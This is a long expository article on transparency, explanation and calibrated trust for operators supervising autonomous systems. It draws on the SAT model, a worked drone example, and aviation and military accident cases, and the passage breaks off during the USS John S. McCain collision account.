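# Transparency, explanation and operator trust in autonomous systems

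## What do transparency, explanation and trust mean for the operator of an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions for a time without step-by-step human commands. Many such systems still have an operator who directs, supervises or can override them while they work. Examples include a drone crew, an airline pilot using autopilot, a power plant controller and an engineer overseeing a software agent. Researchers in human factors, a field between psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines, have asked for more than forty years how an operator should decide when to rely on the machine and when to step in. Designers and regulators commonly answer that the operator must understand the system before trusting it. Whether that is right depends largely on what "understand" and "trust" mean.

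An operator at a ground station might supervise four uncrewed aircraft, each searching its own strip of coast. Suddenly the northernmost aircraft turns east, away from its planned route. It may be avoiding ice or covering a strip that another aircraft has left unsearched, or it may be following a false GPS signal out to sea. The operator has perhaps half a minute to decide what to do, while also monitoring the other three aircraft.

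How much the operator can find out in that half minute depends on the system's *transparency*, the degree to which the operator can see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. An account of why the aircraft turned is an *explanation*. *Trust* is the operator's attitude that the aircraft will help get the search done, although the outcome is uncertain. *Trustworthiness* is how well the aircraft performs and keeps to its purpose, whatever anyone believes about it. Letting the turn go ahead is *reliance*, which is an action rather than an attitude. An operator who doesn't trust the aircraft may still rely on it because another one is low on fuel.

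### Approving, watching and delegating

The operator in this example draws the search area on a map, and the autopilot works the control surfaces. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described this kind of work as supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions now and then and continually receives information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through sensors and actuators.

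Supervisors can hold very different amounts of authority. The US Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, described three divisions of it in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The board took them from a 2012 directive on weapons, but they fit search aircraft just as well:

- Approving each action ("in the loop"): the aircraft proposes the turn and waits for a yes.
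- Watching with a power to override ("on the loop"): the aircraft turns, and the operator can cancel the turn.
- Delegating the whole task: after launch the aircraft chooses its own turns and needs no further human intervention.

An operator who approves actions needs to know the reasons for an action before the system takes it. One who monitors the system first has to notice that it has acted, and one who delegates has to know before launch where the system tends to fail.

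An operator's power to override a system is useful only to the extent that there is time to use it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research by the US scientific academies, considers systems that run too fast, or handle too much data, for manual control. A person on the loop of such a system is not expected to catch an error before it happens, but may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour for the next round. So "a human on the loop" can mean someone who is able to prevent an error or someone who can only respond after the damage is done.

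### Seeing through and seeing into

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in this literature. It can mean that people don't notice the automation, or that they can see how it works. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls the first "seeing-through" and the second "seeing-into".

A firefighting robot illustrates both senses of transparency. In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) describes how the Limburg-Noord fire brigade in the Netherlands sent a remote-controlled robot into parts of a burning store that were too dangerous for its crew in May 2025. People who steer such a robot want to see through it. With little delay and good feedback from the controls, they can attend to the fire as if they were there. But steering by camera is hard in smoke and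 adds to the crew's workload, so Verhagen built a system in which the robot proposes its next destination, gives a reason and drives there on its own. The crew then needs to see into the robot. This second sense is the one that matters for supervision, because people can't supervise a machine they no longer notice.

A National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency from explainability by timing. Display transparency shows the operator what the system is doing in real time, whereas explainability provides the logic or factors behind an action in retrospect. The committee expects that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the display, and that explanations will help them later by improving their knowledge of the system before the next mission. When people have time to read and think before deciding, both can directly inform the decision.

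Verhagen distinguishes transparency from explainability by content, with transparency disclosing information and explainability clarifying it. A robot is transparent when it announces that it will search the kitchen, and it is explaining itself when it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there. A reason that appears live on the operator's screen is therefore an explanation for Verhagen but may count as display transparency for the National Academies. Verhagen also collected published definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that each term had been defined at least once as how understandable the system is to humans. Because the definitions overlap, anyone comparing experiments on "transparency" has to check what was on the screen in each one.

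*Interpretability* is best used more narrowly, for the degree to which people can understand how a model's inner workings produce its outputs. If the search aircraft plans its route by written rules, an engineer can trace the eastward turn to a particular rule. If it uses a *learned model*, a program (usually a neural network) whose behaviour comes from training on data, there may be no such rule. Endsley (2023) notes in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that even the developers often do not know which features of a situation such a model uses. Engineers can apply a separate method afterwards to produce a *post-hoc explanation*, which raises the question of its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output.

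Interpretability and transparency can therefore vary independently. A screen may show the aircraft's heading, its destination and the ice ahead of it even though nobody can say how the network weighed them. A route planner may be simple enough to work through on paper, but that does not help an operator whose screen shows only a dot.

### Trust as an attitude

Most of this field builds on the account of trust in John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Other writers had defined it as a willingness to take a risk, or as the risky act itself. Lee and See object that these definitions mix trust up with everything else that shapes behaviour. They borrow a chain from social psychology in which beliefs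 shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this chain, and reliance is the behaviour.

Operators who trust automation do not always rely on it. They may have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People who have little trust in the machine and a lot of confidence in themselves also tend to take manual control. Lee and See cite one experiment in which people had more confidence in their own ability than in the automation, even though it was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Trust questionnaires and counts of how often operators leave the machine in charge are therefore poor substitutes for each other.

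What does the attitude rest on? Lee and See name three bases.

*Performance* is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and ability to achieve the operator's goals. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether its current use is one they intended. The coastal operator might trust the aircraft because it has flown two hundred searches without trouble, because the way it plans around ice makes sense, or because its makers designed it for this sort of coast.

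Different events affect each of these bases of trust. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust on all three. Changes in how well the system performed mainly affected the performance ratings, while the presence or absence of a fault mainly affected the process ratings. People also infer one basis from another, guessing how a system works from its record, or what its record is from how it works. Trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and can collapse quickly when it rests on only one.

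An operator's trust does not necessarily fall in proportion to the harm a fault causes. In the studies that Lee and See review, a system's worst behaviour affected trust more than its average behaviour, and a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced trust more than a large constant one. People kept relying on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand and could work around it.

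### When trust fits the machine

The goal is *calibrated trust*, which rises and falls with the system's actual trustworthiness, rather than more trust. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when it falls short. They also require resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes more capable systems from less capable ones. An operator who trusts a system that is right half the time about as much as one that is nearly always right has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust matches the capability of a particular part of the system or its capability at a particular moment. If the aircraft navigates well over land and badly near a GPS jammer, a single overall level of trust will be wrong in at least one of those situations, even if it is sensible on average.

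Poorly calibrated trust leads to two failures that the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named in 1997. *Misuse* is relying on automation inappropriately, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. *Disuse* is rejecting automation that could have helped, as operators in some paper mills did with their automated controllers. For single decisions, the usual terms are overreliance and underreliance.

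| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **System is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

The system's trustworthiness determines how often each row occurs, and reliance is the operator's choice of column. Trust is not in the table because it is a state of mind that only inclines the operator toward one column or the other.

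An invented example shows why the cells need separate counts. Suppose the route planner gets 90 of 100 turns right. An operator who accepts everything has 90 good outcomes and 10 cases of overreliance. A warier operator, who knows about the 10 per cent error rate, rejects 10 turns at random. On average, this operator rejects nine good turns and one bad one, which leaves 82 good outcomes. The overall acceptance rate now matches the planner's reliability exactly, but the results are worse than with blind acceptance. To get more than 90 good outcomes, the operator needs some way to tell which turns are bad. The example also supports Lee and See's point that relying on imperfect automation can be a sound policy even though some acceptances will turn out wrong.

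Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The most capable automation may depend on algorithms that are very hard to follow, so they allow that a simpler, less capable system could sometimes be the better choice, if operators can judge it well enough to use it properly. They don't say how often this is the case.

### What the operator knows

*Situation awareness* is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Endsley's 1988 definition, which is in general use, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. The coastal operator perceives that the aircraft has turned east, comprehends that it is steering around ice, and projects that it will be back on its route in four minutes. An operator can have the first level without the other two. People are also bad at judging their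 own situation awareness. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's self-ratings and objective measures.

A *mental model* is the operator's longer-lasting picture of how the system works and where it fails. It directs attention to what matters and helps the operator form an expectation from scattered readings. An operator who knows that the planner always keeps well away from ice can understand the turn at a glance from the heading and the weather, while one who doesn't will learn much less from the same screen. Mental models are hard to build when a system relies on learned models, because there are no evident rules to teach. Users have to work out how the system behaves from experience, and they often get it wrong. If the system keeps learning in service, a mental model that was accurate in spring may be out of date by autumn, and the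 operator may get no warning of the change.

### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley argues that all this matters more as automation improves, because the more automation designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they must. Endsley calls this the *automation conundrum*. It develops a warning from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation makes the human's job harder and more crucial, since it leaves people to handle the difficult moments while the skills they need fade.

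Endsley attributes the loss of awareness to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, and the lower engagement of people who watch rather than act. The experiments that Lee and See review fit this account, except that people whose only task was to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. People who had other work as well, and whose automation was highly reliable, missed many more. This result held with experienced pilots and rare faults. Ten minutes of manual control in the middle of a session substantially improved detection of later failures. The problem therefore seems to come from the combination of reliable automation and competing work, which anyone supervising four aircraft faces.

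These operators may not be making a mistake. If failures are rare and checking takes time from other tasks, checking seldom may be the best use of their attention. Lee and See offer this explanation alongside the one that blames excessive trust. Under either explanation, the operator is poorly prepared to respond when a failure does occur. Much of the appeal of transparency is that a display showing the system's workings at a glance might keep operators ready to intervene without giving up what the automation does for them. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe this prospect as a potential "free lunch".

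### The claim that understanding comes first

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study is a prominent official source for the idea that operators need to understand a system before they can trust it. The board warned that without trust the US military would not adopt autonomous systems, except for missions that nobody could carry out otherwise. It listed low levels of observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trust. A system is observable if people can see its current state and its effects, and predictable if it gives enough advance signs for them to anticipate what it will do. It is directable if they can step in and correct or stop it in time. It is auditable if it keeps a permanent record of the reasoning behind its actions, in a form that people can follow afterwards.

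Three of these concern what people can know, while the fourth, directability, concerns control. An operator might understand the eastward turn perfectly but have no means of cancelling it. The board's other barriers included machines that sense and "reason" in ways unlike a person's, machines that cannot detect when they have left the conditions they were built for, goals that human and machine do not share, clumsy interfaces, and systems that change as they learn. The board also treated the value of explanation as an open question. Its members said they had grappled with whether a "black box" audit trail that could explain a system's actions would increase trust.

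Later writers make this claim with varying strength. The mildest version is that seeing how a system works helps people trust it appropriately, which is roughly the position behind Lee and See's advice to show operators intermediate results and simplify algorithms where possible. Verhagen argues more firmly that without explanations, people will struggle to trust a system appropriately because they lack accurate mental models of what it can and cannot do. The survey *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2024) goes further, calling explainability central to mutual understanding and trust in time-critical and safety-critical work. It argues that without two-way explanations, the machine becomes a black box and a vital line of communication is lost. Taken literally, the slogan that operators must understand a system before they can trust it is stronger than any of these, since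 it makes understanding a necessary condition for trust.

The versions also differ in what they mean by "understanding" and "trust". "Understanding" may mean knowing what the aircraft is doing now, or knowing how its planner works. "Trust" may mean felt trust or calibrated trust, which require different evidence. Operators who feel confident in a machine whose workings they cannot see are a counterexample to the claim about felt trust, but their confidence is little evidence about calibrated trust until someone has checked whether they also step in at the right moments.

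## What does an operator need to know about the machine?

An operator supervising four aircraft can't take in everything an engineer knows about them, so "understanding the machine" has to mean knowing selected things about it. Several research groups have proposed what those things should be. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out one of the best-known proposals, usually called the SAT model. In this model, an agent is a robot or program that acts with some independence, and transparency is how well the interface lets an operator understand the agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning.

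### The three SAT levels

The model sorts what a display can show into three levels. Chen (2021), in *Transparent Communications for Effective Human-Autonomy Teaming*, later attached a plain question to each:

- Level 1: What is going on, and what is the agent trying to achieve? The display gives the agent's current state, its goals and the action it is taking or proposing.
- Level 2: Why is the agent doing it? The display gives the reasoning behind the action and the constraints that the agent took into account.
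- Level 3: What should the operator expect to happen? The display gives predicted outcomes, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The pattern follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, comprehending and projecting). Endsley described what a person knows, whereas SAT describes what the interface should supply. Chen and colleagues also drew on Lee's account of purpose, process and performance, and on a computer science framework that describes a program by its beliefs about the world, the goals it could pursue and those it has committed to.

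Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues call theirs "simply different aspects" of transparency, and a display need not include all of them. An operator short of time may decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without seeing the machine's reasoning.

Nor do they expect more transparency to produce more trust, since a display that reveals an unreliable agent should lower it.

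### A search drone turns back

Suppose one of the aircraft searching the coast is a small electric drone. It is 6 km from its landing site, with 36 per cent of its battery left and four minutes of searching to do. It uses 2 per cent of the battery per minute, and its planner has to keep 15 per cent in reserve for landing. In still air the flight home takes six minutes, so the drone could finish its strip and land with 16 per cent. But a headwind of 24 km/h has developed, which cuts the drone's speed towards home from 60 to 36 km/h and lengthens the flight to ten minutes. Finishing the strip would now leave only 8 per cent on landing. The drone therefore stops searching and turns for home at once, which should leave it 16 per cent on landing.

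An operator who sees only a dot leaving its route can't tell this from a fault. Each SAT level would add something:

| SAT level | Message | Symbol | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search stopped. Returning to landing site. Battery 36%. | Solid line from the drone to the landing site, with the abandoned part of the strip in grey | Is this a deliberate action, or a fault that needs attention now? |
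| 2 | Headwind 24 km/h. Too little battery to finish the strip and keep the 15% reserve. | Wind arrow, and a battery bar with a red line at 15% | Are the reasons sound, or should the operator correct the wind figure or change the reserve? |
| 3 | Landing in about 10 minutes with 12–19% battery. Last 2 km of the strip unsearched. | Shaded band on the battery bar, with the missed 2 km hatched on the map | Accept the result, send another aircraft, or order the drone to carry on? |

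With level 1 alone, the operator can rule out the worst explanations and go back to the other three aircraft. Level 2 matters when the operator has information that the planner lacks, such as that the wind sensor has been reading high all week, or that a rescue boat 2 km away has room on its deck for the drone to land. Level 3 shifts the operator's attention from the drone to the search, because somebody still has to cover the last 2 km.

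The battery bar is adapted from a fuel display by Kilgore and Voshell that Chen and colleagues describe. The fuel display shows the whole tank as an array of blocks, with a different colour for the fuel each plan needs, grey for the reserve and a bright red line at the point where the vehicle must refuel. When a new plan would take the tank below the line, the blocks under the line change colour, so the operator can see that the plan breaks the constraint and doesn't have to work this out from a percentage. Chen and colleagues also describe a prototype control station that draws a proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the route. The drone's line is solid from the start because the drone turns without waiting for approval.

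A level 2 display can also show what information the agent lacks. In one that the Army laboratory designed for a ground robot accompanying a squad of soldiers, a blue phone-mast icon means the robot needs more information about signal strength. The drone's equivalent might be a symbol for "no recent wind reading at the landing site".

The range of 12 to 19 per cent in the third message comes from letting the wind vary between 18 and 30 km/h. A designer could have shown the "probability of keeping the reserve" instead, but people handle probabilities badly. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same change written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. They recommend ranges and graphics, though they admit that the literature is "anything but clear" about the best format. In one air traffic study that they review, marking the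 uncertainty around aircraft speed and heading helped people more than a single probability did, with or without the logic behind it. Adding the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy.

### Correcting the machine

The original SAT levels describe information flowing from the agent to the operator, so an operator who disagrees with the drone's reasons can't respond through the three messages. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to cover communication in both directions. In this version, called the dynamic SAT model, the operator can change the agent's goal, question its reasoning or correct its forecast, and a change to one carries through to the other two. The agent also revises its plan when events don't match its forecast.

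In one example, a planner takes three constraints into account, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them is unimportant. The operator tells the planner to ignore that constraint. Without the level 2 display, the operator might never have realised that the constraint was making the plan worse.

On the coast, the operator may have a report of a person on the last 2 km of beach and decide that the search is worth risking the drone. The operator lowers the reserve to 5 per cent, and the planner recalculates. Finishing the strip now satisfies the rule, with about 8 per cent expected to be left on landing. But the estimate ranges from 4 to 11 per cent, so a strong enough wind would still break the new limit. The operator has changed a level 2 constraint and needs level 3 information to see what might happen as a result.

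Two-way communication also takes time and attention. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suggest that it could reduce information overload by letting operators specify what they need, but they had not yet tested this. They also note that a chat box would require either a lot of operator training or an agent with robust language skills. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* cites a 2019 analysis by Barnes and colleagues, who list achieving a natural rhythm of "pushing and pulling information" among the main challenges. For example, a drone that reports every small correction will distract its operator, but if it reports only when asked, the operator may not find out about the wind.

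*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) treats control as part of the problem from the start. It builds its method on observability, predictability and directability, three of the qualities that the Defense Science Board later listed among its conditions for trust, and applies all three to both the operator and the drone. The drone also needs information about relevant parts of the operator's status and needs to plan around what the operator does. Either can direct the other, by a command or by something as mild as a drone's warning about the wind.

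They argue that these needs come from interdependence, the relationships that people and machines use to manage what each requires from the other. A blind person who gets a guide dog to help find the way has a new need, which is some means of telling the dog where to go. Similarly, once a drone chooses its own turns, the operator needs a way to redirect it.

The method starts from the work rather than from a list of things to display. Designers break the job into small tasks and mark how well the operator and the machine could each do every task alone, and how much the other could help. For example, in deciding when to turn back, the drone can calculate its energy use faster than any person, but only the operator knows about the boat or the report from the beach. So the interface has to show the reserve rule and let the operator change it, but it doesn't have to show the aerodynamics. Johnson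 and colleagues say that designers should aim for sufficient rather than maximum observability, predictability and directability, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. SAT gives designers categories of information to display, but much less help in deciding how much is enough.

The case for including control is clearest when operators lack it. Johnson and colleagues cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of a science team working with a robot in the desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out their commands, which made problems hard to diagnose, and they were often unsure why it had made a decision. Only the robot could perform certain actions, and the team had no authority over it in those situations. A better explanation would have helped the scientists diagnose problems and understand the robot's decisions, but it wouldn't have given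 them that authority.

### The robot, the task and the team

SAT is mostly about the agent, but an operator can understand an agent very well and still misjudge the job. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, cast the net wider a year before SAT appeared. He divides what a robot should convey about itself and its world into four "models":

- The intentional model covers why designers built the robot and what general priorities govern its behaviour, including whether it might ever override a human order.
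- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its errors and how capable it is in the present conditions.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions and from what data.
- The environment model covers what it has registered about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search robot that hovers over one spot. The hovering makes sense if the operator knows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base. The analytical model matters when a data source fails. If an operator knows that the robot locates emergencies from satellite images and ground sensors, and learns that someone has compromised the sensors, they have good reason to take over more of the navigation.

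Most of this fits somewhere in SAT. The intentional model fits least well because it includes priorities that apply on every flight. For example, our drone puts getting home ahead of finishing the search. This priority explains its behaviour better than any single wind reading, and an operator needs to know about it before a rescue begins.

Lyons also adds information about the human, which the 2014 version of SAT left out. A teamwork model shows who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human state model shows what the robot has detected about the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. If the operator is overloaded, the robot might suggest handling more of the work itself. This could help someone watching four aircraft, but it also gives that person another machine judgement to check when checking is hardest. The 2018 extension of SAT covers roles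 and responsibilities and gives the agent an understanding of the human's goals and constraints. Lyons goes further by having the robot monitor the operator's physical and emotional condition.

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* offers a simpler division. It argues that people working with AI need situation awareness of the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork. For the coastal operator, taskwork includes the missing person, the weather and the parts of the coast still to search. Agent awareness covers the drone's battery, intentions and limits. Teamwork awareness covers who will search the abandoned 2 km. Even with all three SAT messages on the screen, the operator might follow every detail of the drone's return and wrongly assume that the next aircraft will search that stretch automatically.

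Endsley and SAT also differ over uncertainty. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues place it at level 3, since predictions depend on things that nobody knows precisely. The National Academies describe a model by Endsley and Jones in which uncertainty enters at every stage: the data may be old or contradictory, the system may misclassify what it detects, its forecast may be inaccurate, and the chosen action may not bring the desired result. Endsley and Jones's model seems better here, because an operator who sees a wide band around the predicted landing charge can't tell whether the wind is variable or the battery gauge is faulty, and these call for different responses. The Army laboratory's own squad robot display showed uncertainty about the present scene, drawing blurred halos around objects when the robot's estimate of their position was uncertain.

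### Before, during and after the flight

The human factors researcher Christopher Miller objects to putting all the information these models list on the operator's screen, because an operator in the middle of a demanding military mission will often be too busy to review and evaluate an AI system's performance. As the National Academies summarise his argument, much of the transparency must therefore come earlier, in training, planning and briefings, or later, in debriefings and reviews. People then build up transparency over the whole time they work with a system.

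The argument is even stronger when the operator loses contact with the vehicle. Chen and colleagues describe a display for a vehicle that has lost its radio link. A large red X marks where contact ended, a dashed line shows where the vehicle was going, and a new dashed line with an arrow shows where its programming should now be taking it. A circle marks where it will go once contact returns. The vehicle can't send new reasons while the link is down, so the operator can follow the display only because somebody decided beforehand what the vehicle would do if the link failed.

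Endsley and others conclude nearly the opposite about systems that learn. They argue that operators' training goes out of date as the system changes, so the live display has to make up for what the training no longer covers.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Endsley also treats explanation as mainly retrospective. Miller's objection applies most to information that takes time to study. The main disagreement is over level 2, and the answer probably depends on how long the reason is. An operator can absorb "headwind" and an arrow at a glance. A comparison of six candidate routes, with the weight the planner gave each factor, would be useless during the flight.

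The search drone's live display should show information that changes during the mission and could affect a decision the operator can still make. That means the drone's position and new destination, its battery level, the constraint that forced it to turn, its expected landing and the part of the coast it will miss. The display should also include the control for changing the reserve and a warning if the wind or battery readings become unreliable.

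The manual and training should cover what stays the same from one flight to the next: that the drone prioritises its return over the search, why the reserve is 15 per cent, how the drone estimates the wind, in what weather that estimate tends to fail, and what the drone does when it loses contact. Lyons likewise proposes teaching a robot's purpose and how it analyses data largely through training, and suggests that operators practise with the robot to learn how it behaves in particular tasks and surroundings. He also warns about studies in which novices use a robot briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how people perceive it and rely on it. A display may seem essential in such a study because it gives novices information that a trained crew already has.

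The full record of the planner's reasoning belongs in the review after landing, when the crew can compare the predicted 16 per cent with the actual figure and see which alternatives the planner rejected. If the drone keeps turning back too early, they can change the rule or the briefing before the next search. If the system learns, the crew also needs a briefing on how it has changed since the last mission. Chen lists how to convey newly acquired capabilities as an open challenge.

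### Do the levels mean the same thing in every study?

Experiments could help to settle which information to show on the live display, and several have found that operators make better choices when the display adds the agent's reasons. The results are hard to compare, though, even when studies use the same numbered levels of transparency. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five studies for Australia's defence research organisation and found that the amount and kind of information at each level varied between them.

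All five studies added the agent's reasoning at the second step, but they differed in what they added after that. Mercado and colleagues added uncertainty at the third step, whereas Selkowitz and colleagues added predicted outcomes there and uncertainty at a fourth. In a study by Wright and colleagues, the third step added only the time at which the agent had received its information. Selkowitz and colleagues also introduced forecasts of resource use at the third step, but an earlier study by Wright and colleagues included them on its most basic display, which coloured routes by the energy or time they would require. Findings on whether "high transparency" helped could therefore be about quite different screens. Only three of the five studies used SAT to define their levels, so the model doesn't explain all of these differences.

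Some of the overlap between levels comes from the model's own description. Chen and colleagues list an agent's performance history under both level 2 and level 3, and they mention fuel under levels 1 and 2. The drone shows why such overlaps are hard to avoid. Its battery charge is part of its current state, the shortage of charge is its reason for turning back, and the charge left on landing is a predicted outcome. Even the reason depends on a forecast of what would have happened if the drone had carried on. For any machine that plans ahead, the reasons for its actions will tend to overlap with its predictions.

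The best defence of SAT is that its levels were meant as different aspects of transparency, not different amounts of it. If so, the same battery reading can properly appear under more than one level, depending on which question it answers for the operator. Despite the criticism, the model still works fairly well as a checklist for designers, since a team that works through the three questions is less likely to leave out the reason or the consequence.

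The defence is much weaker when applied to the experiments. Most of them add each level to the ones below, so operators who get more kinds of information also have more to read, and either could change their performance. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare individual items on displays that take equally long to read, for instance by showing one group the wind and another the predicted landing charge. The National Academies committee found that the information in transparency studies varied widely, and concluded that researchers still need to establish which kinds are most valuable in real time.

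## What happens when operators cannot see what automation is doing?

Accident reports are rougher evidence than display experiments, because investigators usually find several causes and can't rerun the accident with a better display. But the reports record what trained crews saw, believed and did when the consequences were real. Much of the research on such failures began with airline pilots who lost track of what their autopilots were set to do.

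### Losing track of the mode

A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine behaves and responds to the operator's inputs. On early Airbus A320s, the same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Dialling in 33 could produce a gentle descent of 3.3 degrees or a steep one of 3,300 feet a minute. A pilot who enters a number meant for one mode while the autopilot is in the other makes a *mode error*. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the textbook *Behind Human Error*, treats this as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the user loses track of the mode and the device responds to the same input differently in each one.

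Modes can also change without a direct command. When an aircraft nears the altitude the pilot selected, the autopilot switches by itself from climbing to levelling off. On some aircraft, a pilot who adjusts the rate of climb during those few seconds unintentionally cancels the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbs through the selected altitude.

Crews sometimes switch a mode on by accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on the 2019 crash of a Boeing 767 in Texas, *Rapid Descent and Crash into Water, Atlas Air Inc. Flight 3591* (2020), lists accidentally activating the go-around mode among the safety issues. Pilots use this mode to abandon a landing and climb away. The aircraft descended rapidly from about 6,000 feet into a marsh, and all three people on board died.

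Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots work with the flight management system, the computer that helps to plan and fly the route. Their 1993 NASA report combines pilots' experiences in service with an experiment on how well they understood the system and kept track of it. More modes make automation more flexible, but Sarter and Woods argue in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) that this flexibility demands more of the pilot, who has to know more about how the system works to choose a mode and then has to keep checking which mode it is in.

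The NASA paper *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three difficulties: misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, and failing to predict what comes next. These roughly match the questions pilots often ask about their automation (what is it doing, why, and what next?), which are close to Chen's questions for the SAT levels. A display of the mode's name helps with the first difficulty, but a pilot can read it correctly and still misunderstand how the system behaves or fail to predict what comes next.

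Researchers call the result an *automation surprise*, in which the automation does something its supervisor did not expect. In an aviation safety magazine, Immanuel Barshi traces discussions of such surprises from 1989 to 2024 and concludes that people still struggle to supervise automation.

### A missile symbol on a radar screen

Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards it. The battery's crew sent an electronic challenge to the object's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which should answer automatically if an aircraft is friendly,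 but received no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains why the soldiers had so little basis for doubting the symbol. The Patriot computer identified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a Tornado starting its descent, because they covered the many kinds found around the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

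The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

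The IFF challenge was also a weaker check than it looked. The computer already counted a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew were partly confirming the computer's conclusion with evidence it had already used. The battery could challenge aircraft with an encrypted code, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq were using.

The Tornado's crew also had a hidden failure. The navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times, but the board concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely in its power supply. Certain power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The crew could use the procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed.

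*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found the battery had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but said the rules were one of the contributory factors. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A display showing how loosely the track fitted the missile category might have given them a reason to wait, but it is much less certain that this would have outweighed their training when a missile seemed to be a minute away.

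After the inquiry, the Ministry of Defence planned to make every aircraft complete an IFF check with a control authority after take-off, and to modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, two Patriots had brought down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). A second loss so soon makes it harder to blame the first on one faulty transponder.

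### A destroyer that seemed to lose its steering

The screens on the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* showed most of what the crew needed to know. Its captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, did not trust the ship's new touchscreen system for steering and speed. He and two other captains had agreed that the system's automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that the system issued 63 alerts in August 2017 alone. Most concerned the steering, and the crew quickly resolved most of them.

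Before dawn on 21 August, as the ship approached the Singapore Strait, Sanchez ordered the steering into backup manual mode. He didn't realise that this removed a safeguard. In the normal computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to confirm a transfer of steering, but in backup mode sailors at any station could take control without that confirmation, so that they could still steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

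*Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, reconstructs the next few minutes. Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. At about 5:20 he ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. During the handover, steering control also moved to the lee helm. The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering.

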